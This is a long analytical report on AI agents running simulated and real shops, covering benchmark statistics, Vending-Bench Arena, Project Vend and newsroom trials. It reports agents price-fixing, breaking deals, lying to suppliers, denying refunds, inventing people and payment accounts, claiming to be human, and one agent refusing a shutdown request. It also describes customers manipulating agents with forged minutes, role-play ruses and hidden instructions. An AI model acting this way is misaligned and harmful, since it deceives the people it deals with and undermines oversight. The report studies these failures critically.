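DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a campus machine on day 125 and returned the next day to add four items. The machine earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits. GLM requested four units of a product for each of four machines when only three units remained. It corrected the mistake by sending all three units to one machine, but made the same four requests five days later.

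The rule-based program takes existing stock and recent sales into account before it orders, so it would hardly have bought 80 more units of an unsold product. The agents could have done the same calculation, since they had a tool for querying the business's records and a notebook for saving rules that worked. In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on, although seasonal changes may explain part of the slowdown.

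### What three runs can establish

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so Kimi K3's is 41.75 ÷ 91.52, or 45.6%. Three runs ending at about 50,000, 92,000 and 133,000 yuan would produce that figure. Someone who saw only one of these runs could conclude that Kimi was nearly as good as DeepSeek, or that it barely made a profit.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the average a model would reach over many runs. If results follow a bell curve, the interval for three runs is the mean plus or minus 4.303 times the standard deviation divided by √3. For GPT-6.1 Sol:

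309.35 ± 4.303 × 34.09 ÷ √3 = 309.35 ± 84.7

The interval runs from about 224,700 to 394,000 yuan. The rule-based program's 210,970 yuan is just below it, so GPT-6.1 Sol seems to be better than the program.

This conclusion depends on how Shi and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which they don't report. They could have divided the sum of the squared differences by the number of runs or by that number minus one, and the formula above needs the second method. If they used the first to get the published 34.09, the correct value is 41.75 and the interval becomes 205,600 to 413,100 yuan, which includes the program's score. All three runs beat the program, but this is only weak evidence, because a model that beat the program half the time would win all three runs one time in eight. I think GPT-6.1 Sol probably is better, but we would learn far more from a few more runs than from further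 analysis of these three.

The lower rankings are less certain. GLM's lead over DeepSeek is smaller than either model's standard deviation. Even the claim that Kimi's results vary unusually widely is weakly supported, because three runs are too few to measure variation well. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The coefficient of variation could therefore be anywhere above roughly 24% for Kimi, and from about 6% to 69% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Two more runs per model would halve the width of the confidence interval for its mean, if the standard deviation stayed the same.

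Every model worked in the same simulated world, with the same sites, products and random seed (the number that starts the simulator's random draws). The intervals therefore describe only how much a model's results vary in that world. More runs there would not show how the results would change in a different city or in a year with different costs. Shi and colleagues ran the program with three seeds, and its result varied by only 1.1%. That suggests the random draws matter little to a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent that reacts to every small change could be more sensitive to them.

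### Three people with an online store

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, has a better human comparison. People and models each ran an online store for a simulated year, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. The store could list 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843 real ones. The supplier shipped each item after a customer bought it, so the store held no stock.

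Three people with no experience of online selling each ran the store for the full year, over five calendar days, and finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two kinds of scaffolding. The best of the sixteen combinations, Qwen3.7-Max with a system called Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. Its three runs had a coefficient of variation of 55.1%, so its true average is very uncertain. But even the top of a 95% confidence interval, about 141,000 yuan, is well below the human average.

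The people won by selling more, at a lower profit margin. They handled 9,442 orders on average, compared with 1,929 for Qwen. They also took some action in every 12-hour period of the year, while most of the models became less active. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its store could not recover, and it did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. Claude Opus 4.8 removed weak products on the false assumption that this would send more customers to the others, and its store shrank from 47 products to three.

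This result seems to contradict the first Vending-Bench, where Sonnet beat the human player on average. But the people in MerchantBench had five days, while the Vending-Bench player had five hours and got through only 67 simulated days. I give more weight to MerchantBench because it tested newer models and three people rather than one. Three is still a small sample, and we can't tell from the average whether people vary less than models.

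MerchantBench also includes a rule-based program that every day removes products that have not sold for a week or have supplier problems, then finds replacements using keywords from a market report. It averaged 24,480 yuan, and ten of the sixteen combinations beat it, some only narrowly. The models probably did better against this program than against AutoVend's because this one is cruder. A store that holds no stock also doesn't need the calculations that AutoVend's program does well.

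### A program that sees hidden data

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with an "oracle", a hand-written program that can read simulator data the agents can't see. The agents ran a simulated supermarket with 96 products for 180 days, starting with 30,000 and paying rent of 600 a day. The oracle finished with 131,510. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.5 finished with the most money, 24,351, which was less than it started with. Five of the models went out of business before day 180.

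Zhang and colleagues report only each model's longest-surviving run, so these figures overstate how well the models typically do and don't show how much their results vary. The gap between the models and the oracle is also hard to interpret, because part of it comes from information that only the oracle had. Some of the rest comes from inattention, since the models checked or adjusted at most eight products a day, while the oracle checked or adjusted 38.

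### Eighteen models without an outside manager

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and others, is the largest of these studies. It ran 18 models five times each through a simulated year of online selling. Each run started with 100,000 yuan and allowed up to four stores. The study compared the models with one another, not with a person or a program running the same business. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of 1,431,000 yuan. Three models lost money on average.

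Fan and colleagues use simple baselines for bargaining. They score each purchase from 0, for paying the public reference price, to 1, for paying the lowest price the supplier would accept. A buyer who accepted every opening offer would score 0.50, and all the models did better, scoring between 0.60 and 0.81. But most failed to build on the prices they had already negotiated. When they reordered the same item from the same supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid more than they would have if their own past prices had come in random order.

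Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, including some by strong models. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, 702,000 yuan, yet two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any money from sales had arrived. Fan and colleagues report its standard deviation as 616,000 yuan by one formula and 689,000 by another. With the larger figure, a 95% interval for its average runs from below zero to about 1,557,000 yuan, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol's average. Five runs is a small sample when a model either fails in the first month or makes a large profit. An owner choosing a manager would also want to know that 40% of GPT-5.5's runs failed, which can't be seen from the average.

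In E-Commerce Bench, supplier prices and customer demand follow fixed rules, so Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the agents rather than to chance. That reasoning holds for the market, but the models still behave differently from run to run. YC-Bench, which simulates a start-up for a year, has a similar design. Fan and colleagues describe it as deterministic, with clients that follow rules and about 500 actions per run. Business Arena, a simulated shop selling across borders, is instead designed to attribute gains and losses to particular actions.

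### Whether the findings agree

The table compares the best average result in each study with its baseline. RetailBench's figure comes from a single selected run.

| Simulation | Runs per set-up | Baseline | Best model as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 5 | One person, five hours | 263% |
| AutoVend | 3 | Stock-control program | 147% |
| MerchantBench | 3 | Simple listing program | 243% |
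| MerchantBench | 3 | Three people, five days each | 27% |
| RetailBench | Best run only | Program with hidden data | 19% |

These percentages differ mainly because they are measured against different baselines. The best models beat programs that have the same information but fall far short of people who have enough time. Typical models do worse, and most of those in AutoVend lost to a program that costs almost nothing to run.

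The top-ranked model is fairly consistent across the studies. An OpenAI model leads in AutoVend, RetailBench and E-Commerce Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average in MerchantBench when the two kinds of scaffolding count equally. Below first place, the rankings differ a lot between studies. Qwen3.7-Max was in MerchantBench's best single combination of model and scaffolding but came thirteenth of 18 in E-Commerce Bench. With MerchantBench's simpler scaffolding, it averaged only 20,660 yuan, about a third of what it earned with Hermes and less than the listing program earned.

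## Price-fixing, broken deals and lies among competing agents

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, one agent runs a simulated vending machine and can deceive its suppliers and customers, but it has no competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version, several agents run machines at the same location, and each tries to finish the simulated year with a high bank balance of its own. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent can lose a day's sales to a rival with a lower price.

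The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology publication, reports that agents in the July 2026 contest knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent could also report a rival to the site's management.

The agents can use email to form a cartel, a group of sellers who agree on prices instead of competing. Cartels between real companies are illegal in most countries.

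### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial summary of the company's findings. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited three rivals into a pricing agreement. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water at $3 with a competitor and raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when another machine ran out. Shops commonly raise prices when a competitor sells out, so the Kit Kat increase, unlike the water agreement, is not clearly misconduct.

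Opus 4.6 also promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". The model reached its final balance of $8,017 when it ran a machine alone, so price-fixing can't have contributed to it, though TechRadar credits such tactics for the result.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, also lied to suppliers and denied refunds. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in the result. Andon Labs has since confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

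Opus 4.8, released in May, seemed to behave better. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs, but the model still joined cartels. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, noted that the rules didn't forbid agreeing on prices, accepted the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they dropped below the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused for ethical reasons.

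Claude Fable 5 went further in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pact it thought could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

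In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that, after accounting for the number of emails, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

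### The July contest

Andon Labs next had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sell drinks on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. Sol proposed the first cartel, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*. The drinks cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

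Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement, and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Management never intervened. It answered every complaint with the same automated message, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

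Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its runs. It offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they kept their retail prices at the levels it chose, and threatened a price war if they refused. It made up lower quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed minimum prices.

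Across the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. An agent that makes more agreements has more chances to break them, so we can't tell from these counts which model was most likely to break an agreement it had made.

Sol finished the contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average when running a machine alone, but TechRepublic reports that figure as a record average from the competition.

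Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed reported. Both findings could be true, because a model may rarely deceive in a broad set of tests but do so often in a market where lying is profitable and nobody punishes it.

### What undercutting earns

A simpler market with two sellers shows why Sol might propose a minimum price and then go below it. Suppose each bottle costs the sellers $1.50, and 40 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheaper machine. If the prices are equal, each seller gets 20 customers. Before any agreement, competition has pushed both prices down to $1.60.

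| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.15 | $2.15 | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| $2.14 | $2.15 | $25.60 | $0.00 |
| $2.14 | $2.14 | $12.80 | $12.80 |

If both sellers charge the agreed $2.15, each earns an extra $11 a day. But once B has raised its price, A can take every customer by charging one cent less and earn another $12.60 that day. B has the same incentive, so neither can rely on the other's promise.

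Over a longer period, the result depends on how B responds. If B matches the $2.14 price the next day and both sellers stay there, A earns 20 cents a day less than it would have by keeping the agreement. Those losses would take 63 days to cancel out the $12.60. If B instead starts a price war and both return to $1.60, A loses $11 a day and is worse off by the second day of the war.

This is why the threat of a price war can hold a cartel together. Opus 5 responded mildly, only matching Sol's new price. Threats also weaken towards the end of the year because less time is left to carry them out, and on the last day a seller can cheat without any risk of punishment.

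### How far the instructions invite it

If a market has no stated rule against price-fixing, an agent told to do whatever it takes could reasonably conclude that price-fixing is allowed. Management's automatic replies make that conclusion easier to reach. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails, since there was no clear penalty.

The agents' exact goal also affects their incentive to keep a deal. TechRepublic describes the July mission as making more money than the other models, which is different from making as much as possible. In the example above, a cartel that both sellers respect adds $11 a day to each balance and leaves neither ahead. A seller that cares only about beating its rival gains from such an agreement only by breaking it.

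But some models did not collude when faced with much the same temptations. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation from Fable 5. In September, Andon Labs ran four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. Its predecessor had joined cartels in every run, so the change is probably due more to how Anthropic trained the model than to the set-up.

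Despite this improvement, Opus 5.5 refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In a solo run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

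Stricter instructions might prevent some of this. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI managers, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Researchers could run a similar test in the Arena by putting the same models in the same market with and without a sentence forbidding lies and cartels. If that sentence stopped most of the misconduct, companies could prevent much of it by writing better instructions.

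### Whether the models thought it was a game

The agents' victims are simulated, and the agents often seem to know this. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time", according to Claude World. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. One interpretation is that an agent that lies to a simulated supplier is bluffing in a game, so its behaviour tells us little about how it would treat a real supplier.

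Andon Labs instead thinks models want to do whatever their training rewarded but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses, such as being in a simulation. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the same setting, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which is hard to explain if the model believed that nothing in a simulation counts.

Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that what Fable 5 refuses to do depends on how easily someone could detect the misconduct. A quiet agreement on prices is harder to spot than fraud. Alternatively, its training may have included many more examples of refusing fraud than of refusing cartels. One refusal isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

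According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, the researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench provides individual observations, which are not a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Petersson argues that the results still matter because people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has shown that models reliably do.

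He is right that the difference is unproven, but it hasn't been ruled out either. A model could mistake a real shop for a test and cheat its customers, or it could behave well whenever it believes real people are involved. Agents in Andon Labs' real shops have more often lost money by being too generous, although most of the published examples involve older models.

### Whether ruthlessness pays

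If misconduct were the main route to profit, the worst-behaved agents should usually win. They haven't done so in the Arena.

| Contest in 2026 | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds; GPT-5.5 did not |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but behaved better than Opus 4.7 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel |
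| July | GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 broke the most agreements |
| September | GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | All three lied to suppliers; Grok misbehaved in the most ways |

Only the May result might suggest that honesty costs money, but Opus 4.8 had other problems. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It also charged much more for Coke than its competitors did and wouldn't lower the price when sales stopped.

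Individual acts of misconduct can still increase a model's profits. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across its six July runs, while Sol refunded $655. The difference saved Opus 5 about $108 a run, and the simulation seems to have imposed no penalty, though Sol still finished about $400 ahead. Lies to suppliers can also lower the price of every later order, and no contest in the table shows how much a model would have earned without lying. The rankings therefore show that a model can win without being the most ruthless, but they don't show that cheating lowers its profits.

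### Evidence from other simulated markets

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents saw past prices and sales but could not message one another, and their prices still settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, though no version told the agents to collude.

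That experiment supports the view that instructions matter, but it also suggests that a company could forbid its pricing agent to contact competitors and still end up with something like a cartel price. Investigators would find no emails like the ones Andon Labs reads, and competition law is mainly designed to catch explicit agreements.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers and their colleagues (Bansal, Hua et al.) studied a market in which agents also do the buying. Customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. Sellers facing such buyers would have more reason to answer first and less reason to undercut one another by a cent, as Sol did.

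Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate buyers with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and hidden instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulative sellers. How much an agent can earn by lying therefore depends heavily on which model the buyer uses.

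## An AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's offices

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Customers did much of the lying, whereas in Vending-Bench Arena the agents had lied to one another and to simulated suppliers. The shop's agent often believed the customers. The first phase, in spring 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. The second used newer models with better tools, and by that autumn the shop was profitable in most weeks.

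### The first month

Andon Labs' founders recall in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they built the first version in about three days. They reused the original Vending-Bench code and replaced the simulated sales with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. They expected the agent, Claudius, to act like an entrepreneur who reorders the snacks that sell and tries new ones. If one person asked for something unusual, Claudius could wait until five others wanted it too. Instead, it behaved like an assistant and tried to get almost anything people asked for.

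Claudius had instructions not to order much more than the shop could hold, which was about 10 of each product in the machine and 30 in storage. It was free to sell things other than snacks. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others joined in, and Claudius began taking orders for "specialty metal items". It also offered advance orders after a customer suggested it. It refused to sell illegal goods such as methamphetamine.

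The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, TIME reported. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to tungsten cubes. Claudius bought around 40 and sold most of them for less than it had paid. An average loss of $5 a cube would account for the roughly $200 decline.

Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Before delivery costs, the sale would have earned $85, more than 40% of the shop's loss that month. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

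Customers easily got discounts from Claudius. According to TIME, they often argued that it was only fair for them to have a discount code if a colleague had one. Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. A discount of that size would remove all the profit from a snack that costs the shop $1.50 and normally sells for $2.00. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

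For a while, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

### The agent that claimed to wear a blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

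The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its notes that security staff had told it at a meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. The meeting never happened, but Claudius stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

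Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. It acknowledges that the set-up misled Claudius in some ways, such as telling it that its Slack messages were emails. That might have made Claudius suspicious, but it doesn't explain why Claudius said it would wear a blazer. The recovery is also worrying, because it came from Claudius believing a second false story. If the episode had begun on another date, it might have lasted longer.

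### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic first moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It added software to keep records of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The stock list now always included what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on sellers' sites, and payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering. Claudius still needed a person to make purchases.

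Anthropic also instructed Claudius to check the cost and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. For example, if a customer had asked for a metal cube in the first phase, Claudius might have offered it for $40 and then discovered that the supplier charged $60. Under the new procedure, it would look up the $60 price first, quote $80 with a realistic delivery date, send a payment link, and arrange the order after the customer had paid. Because the payment tool creates the link, Claudius is also less able to invent a payment account.

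Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel copies that shared some memory, so that each copy could concentrate on one conversation. Previously, ten people might write about ten different products, and a single agent had to switch between them as messages arrived.

Anthropic says the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes and that the research tools helped a lot. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Better instructions also led it to give fewer discounts, and customers were getting tired of asking for them. Anthropic thinks a separate agent for merchandise helped too, but doubts that an AI "CEO" did.

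### What the profit charts show

Anthropic's chart of weekly results combines all the shop's locations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes large losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. During the second phase, the business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. The best-selling custom product, an Anthropic-branded stress ball, had a profit margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50% loss.

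Adding machines can't turn sales below cost into profits, so Claudius's prices had almost certainly improved. The charts can't show how much of the improvement came from the new models, because Anthropic introduced the models, tools and instructions over the same months. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools in one office and Sonnet 4.5 with the old tools in another would have helped separate the effects.

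Anthropic also doesn't say whether it deducted the cost of running the models or of the hours people spent stocking shelves, either of which could wipe out a small profit. In December, Anthropic joked that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

### Onions, a security guard and an election

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the CEO agent liked the idea, and the CEO agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price turned out higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it turned out lower. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts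 in the United States, and the CEO agent cancelled the plan.

Few human shopkeepers have heard of the Onion Futures Act, but a sensible one might still have asked why a snack shop should bet on onion prices, especially without charging for the risk.

Claudius had less excuse for how it handled shoplifting. When an employee reported seeing people take goods without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway.

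Claudius also ran a vote to choose a name for the CEO agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted a colleague's claim, made without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. After the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had won the election and was now the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. Petersson told Latent Space that, in the same vote, someone convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which then received 164,000 votes.

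### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had lost some of their enthusiasm for tricking Claudius, so Anthropic lent the system to journalists. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) covers three weeks from mid-November. The newsroom tried the first-phase version with Sonnet 3.7 for about a week, then the newer version with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. Claudius began with $1,000, and the newer version could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval.

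At first, when only a few people could write to Claudius, it refused to sell cigarettes and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". The newspaper then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded by announcing a two-hour event at which everything would be free.

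The prices stayed at zero because Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had broken a company rule against revealing someone's identity in the chat and must stop charging for goods. The rule didn't exist, but Claudius obeyed. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

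The newer version ended the giveaway and, for a while, refused requests for lower prices. Long then forged a document describing the business as a company whose mission included bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff. She also forged minutes in which its board suspended the CEO agent's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius warned the CEO agent that the minutes looked like fraud. The CEO agent told Claudius to accept nothing unless a board member confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, the CEO agent accepted the forged decision anyway, and everything was free again.

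Claudius's business went bankrupt. The Wall Street Journal reported a loss of hundreds of dollars in its headline, but in the article it reported that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red after the first round. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference.

### Results from 2026

When Latent Space interviewed the founders in 2026, a host said the machine at Anthropic was now profitable, and the founders didn't dispute it. Backlund said the agents were using the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become less likely to quote prices that were too low. The agents could also use a browser to buy goods from sites such as Amazon.

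Petersson went further at a conference that June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying that the machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. The first claim fits Anthropic's chart fairly well, since the weekly losses stopped roughly six months after the start. Petersson gave no human result to support the second. His own company thinks a good strategy could earn several times as much as the best model has in Vending-Bench 2, though that benchmark simulates a vending machine, which differs from an office shop with many special orders.

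Before the conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to get supplies for the event. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that request too. Vendo did better than the agent in the newsroom, but a single forged letter is a much easier test than Long's campaign.

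Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Andon Labs had reported in August 2025 that none of its vending agents had resisted a shutdown. The two cases may not be comparable. Refusing to obey Andon Labs would be far more worrying than refusing a customer, because an agent that any customer could switch off would be useless as a shopkeeper.

While handling dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent handles one task well but can't keep up with a hundred at once.

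### Whether helpfulness explains the losses

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, and it compares the agents' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. A model trained to satisfy the person it is talking to may grant a request for a discount even when its instructions tell it to make a profit.

Andon Labs reached a similar view after using six models in its vending machines, including some from OpenAI. It found all the agents too eager to please, so the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude. An agent running GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that put goods in an Amazon basket for a person to approve, and kept defending the claim when an Andon Labs employee questioned it. Another OpenAI model invented four members of a pricing team because a customer wanted their names. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it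 found involved agents making things up to please customers.

This explanation fits the discounts best. Claudius could state the argument against them and had announced that they would end, yet it gave in when people asked again. The explanation fits the Irn-Bru offer badly. The customer wanted the drink and would have paid more than six times its price, so an agent that cared only about pleasing people should have ordered it immediately. Missing that sale looks more like poor business judgment. A wish to please also doesn't explain why Claudius invented a Venmo account or a conversation with Sarah.

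Missing tools caused some of the losses, but perhaps fewer than Anthropic's list of improvements suggests. Claudius already had web search in the first phase, but it sold cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without searching first, so the instruction to check first may have helped more than the better browser. In other cases the software was at fault. At one of Andon Labs' machines, the agent could see only customers' names, so it could not distinguish an Andon Labs employee from people who copied the employee's Slack profile to persuade it to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person stopped the purchase.

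Weak memory is harder to assess. It could explain why Claudius brought back discounts days after abolishing them. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom agent lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. But long conversations also give customers more time to argue, and the newsroom trial can't separate the two effects. Researchers could test this by showing Long's forged minutes to a fresh copy of the agent. If it also gave everything away, a full context window would not be the main cause. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, mentioned another possible factor: the newsroom's model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

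The customers clearly affected how much the shop lost. The shop run by Sonnet 3.7 at Anthropic lost about $200 in a month, while the newsroom's version was over $1,000 in the red after about a week. Anthropic's staff weren't typical customers either. Andon Labs says people tried to trick most of its agents several times a day, and accepts that this made the tests less realistic. An agent whose customers only wanted to buy food would probably lose much less.

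The customers' tricks explain why Claudius received so many bad offers, but the best explanation for why it accepted so many of them is its eagerness to please. A human shop assistant who received 140 messages about the Soviet Union would still charge for the crisps.

That eagerness seems to depend on how developers train a model. Andon Labs' founders say that models trained with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, behave less like assistants. In the Arena, later Claude models withheld refunds they owed and threatened competitors with price wars. Those customers and competitors were simulated, so a newer model might still be kinder to a real colleague on Slack. But developers who train a model to stop giving products away also have to make sure it still pays the refunds it owes.

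## AI managers with a lease, a budget and human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave two AI agents businesses to set up and run. Luna got a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, and Mona got a café in Stockholm. Each had a budget and human staff who took instructions over Slack. Both agents got their businesses working but then lost money.

### Andon Market

Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease on Union Street, in the wealthy Cow Hollow district, for $7,500 a month. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that they put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Opus 4.8 by August.

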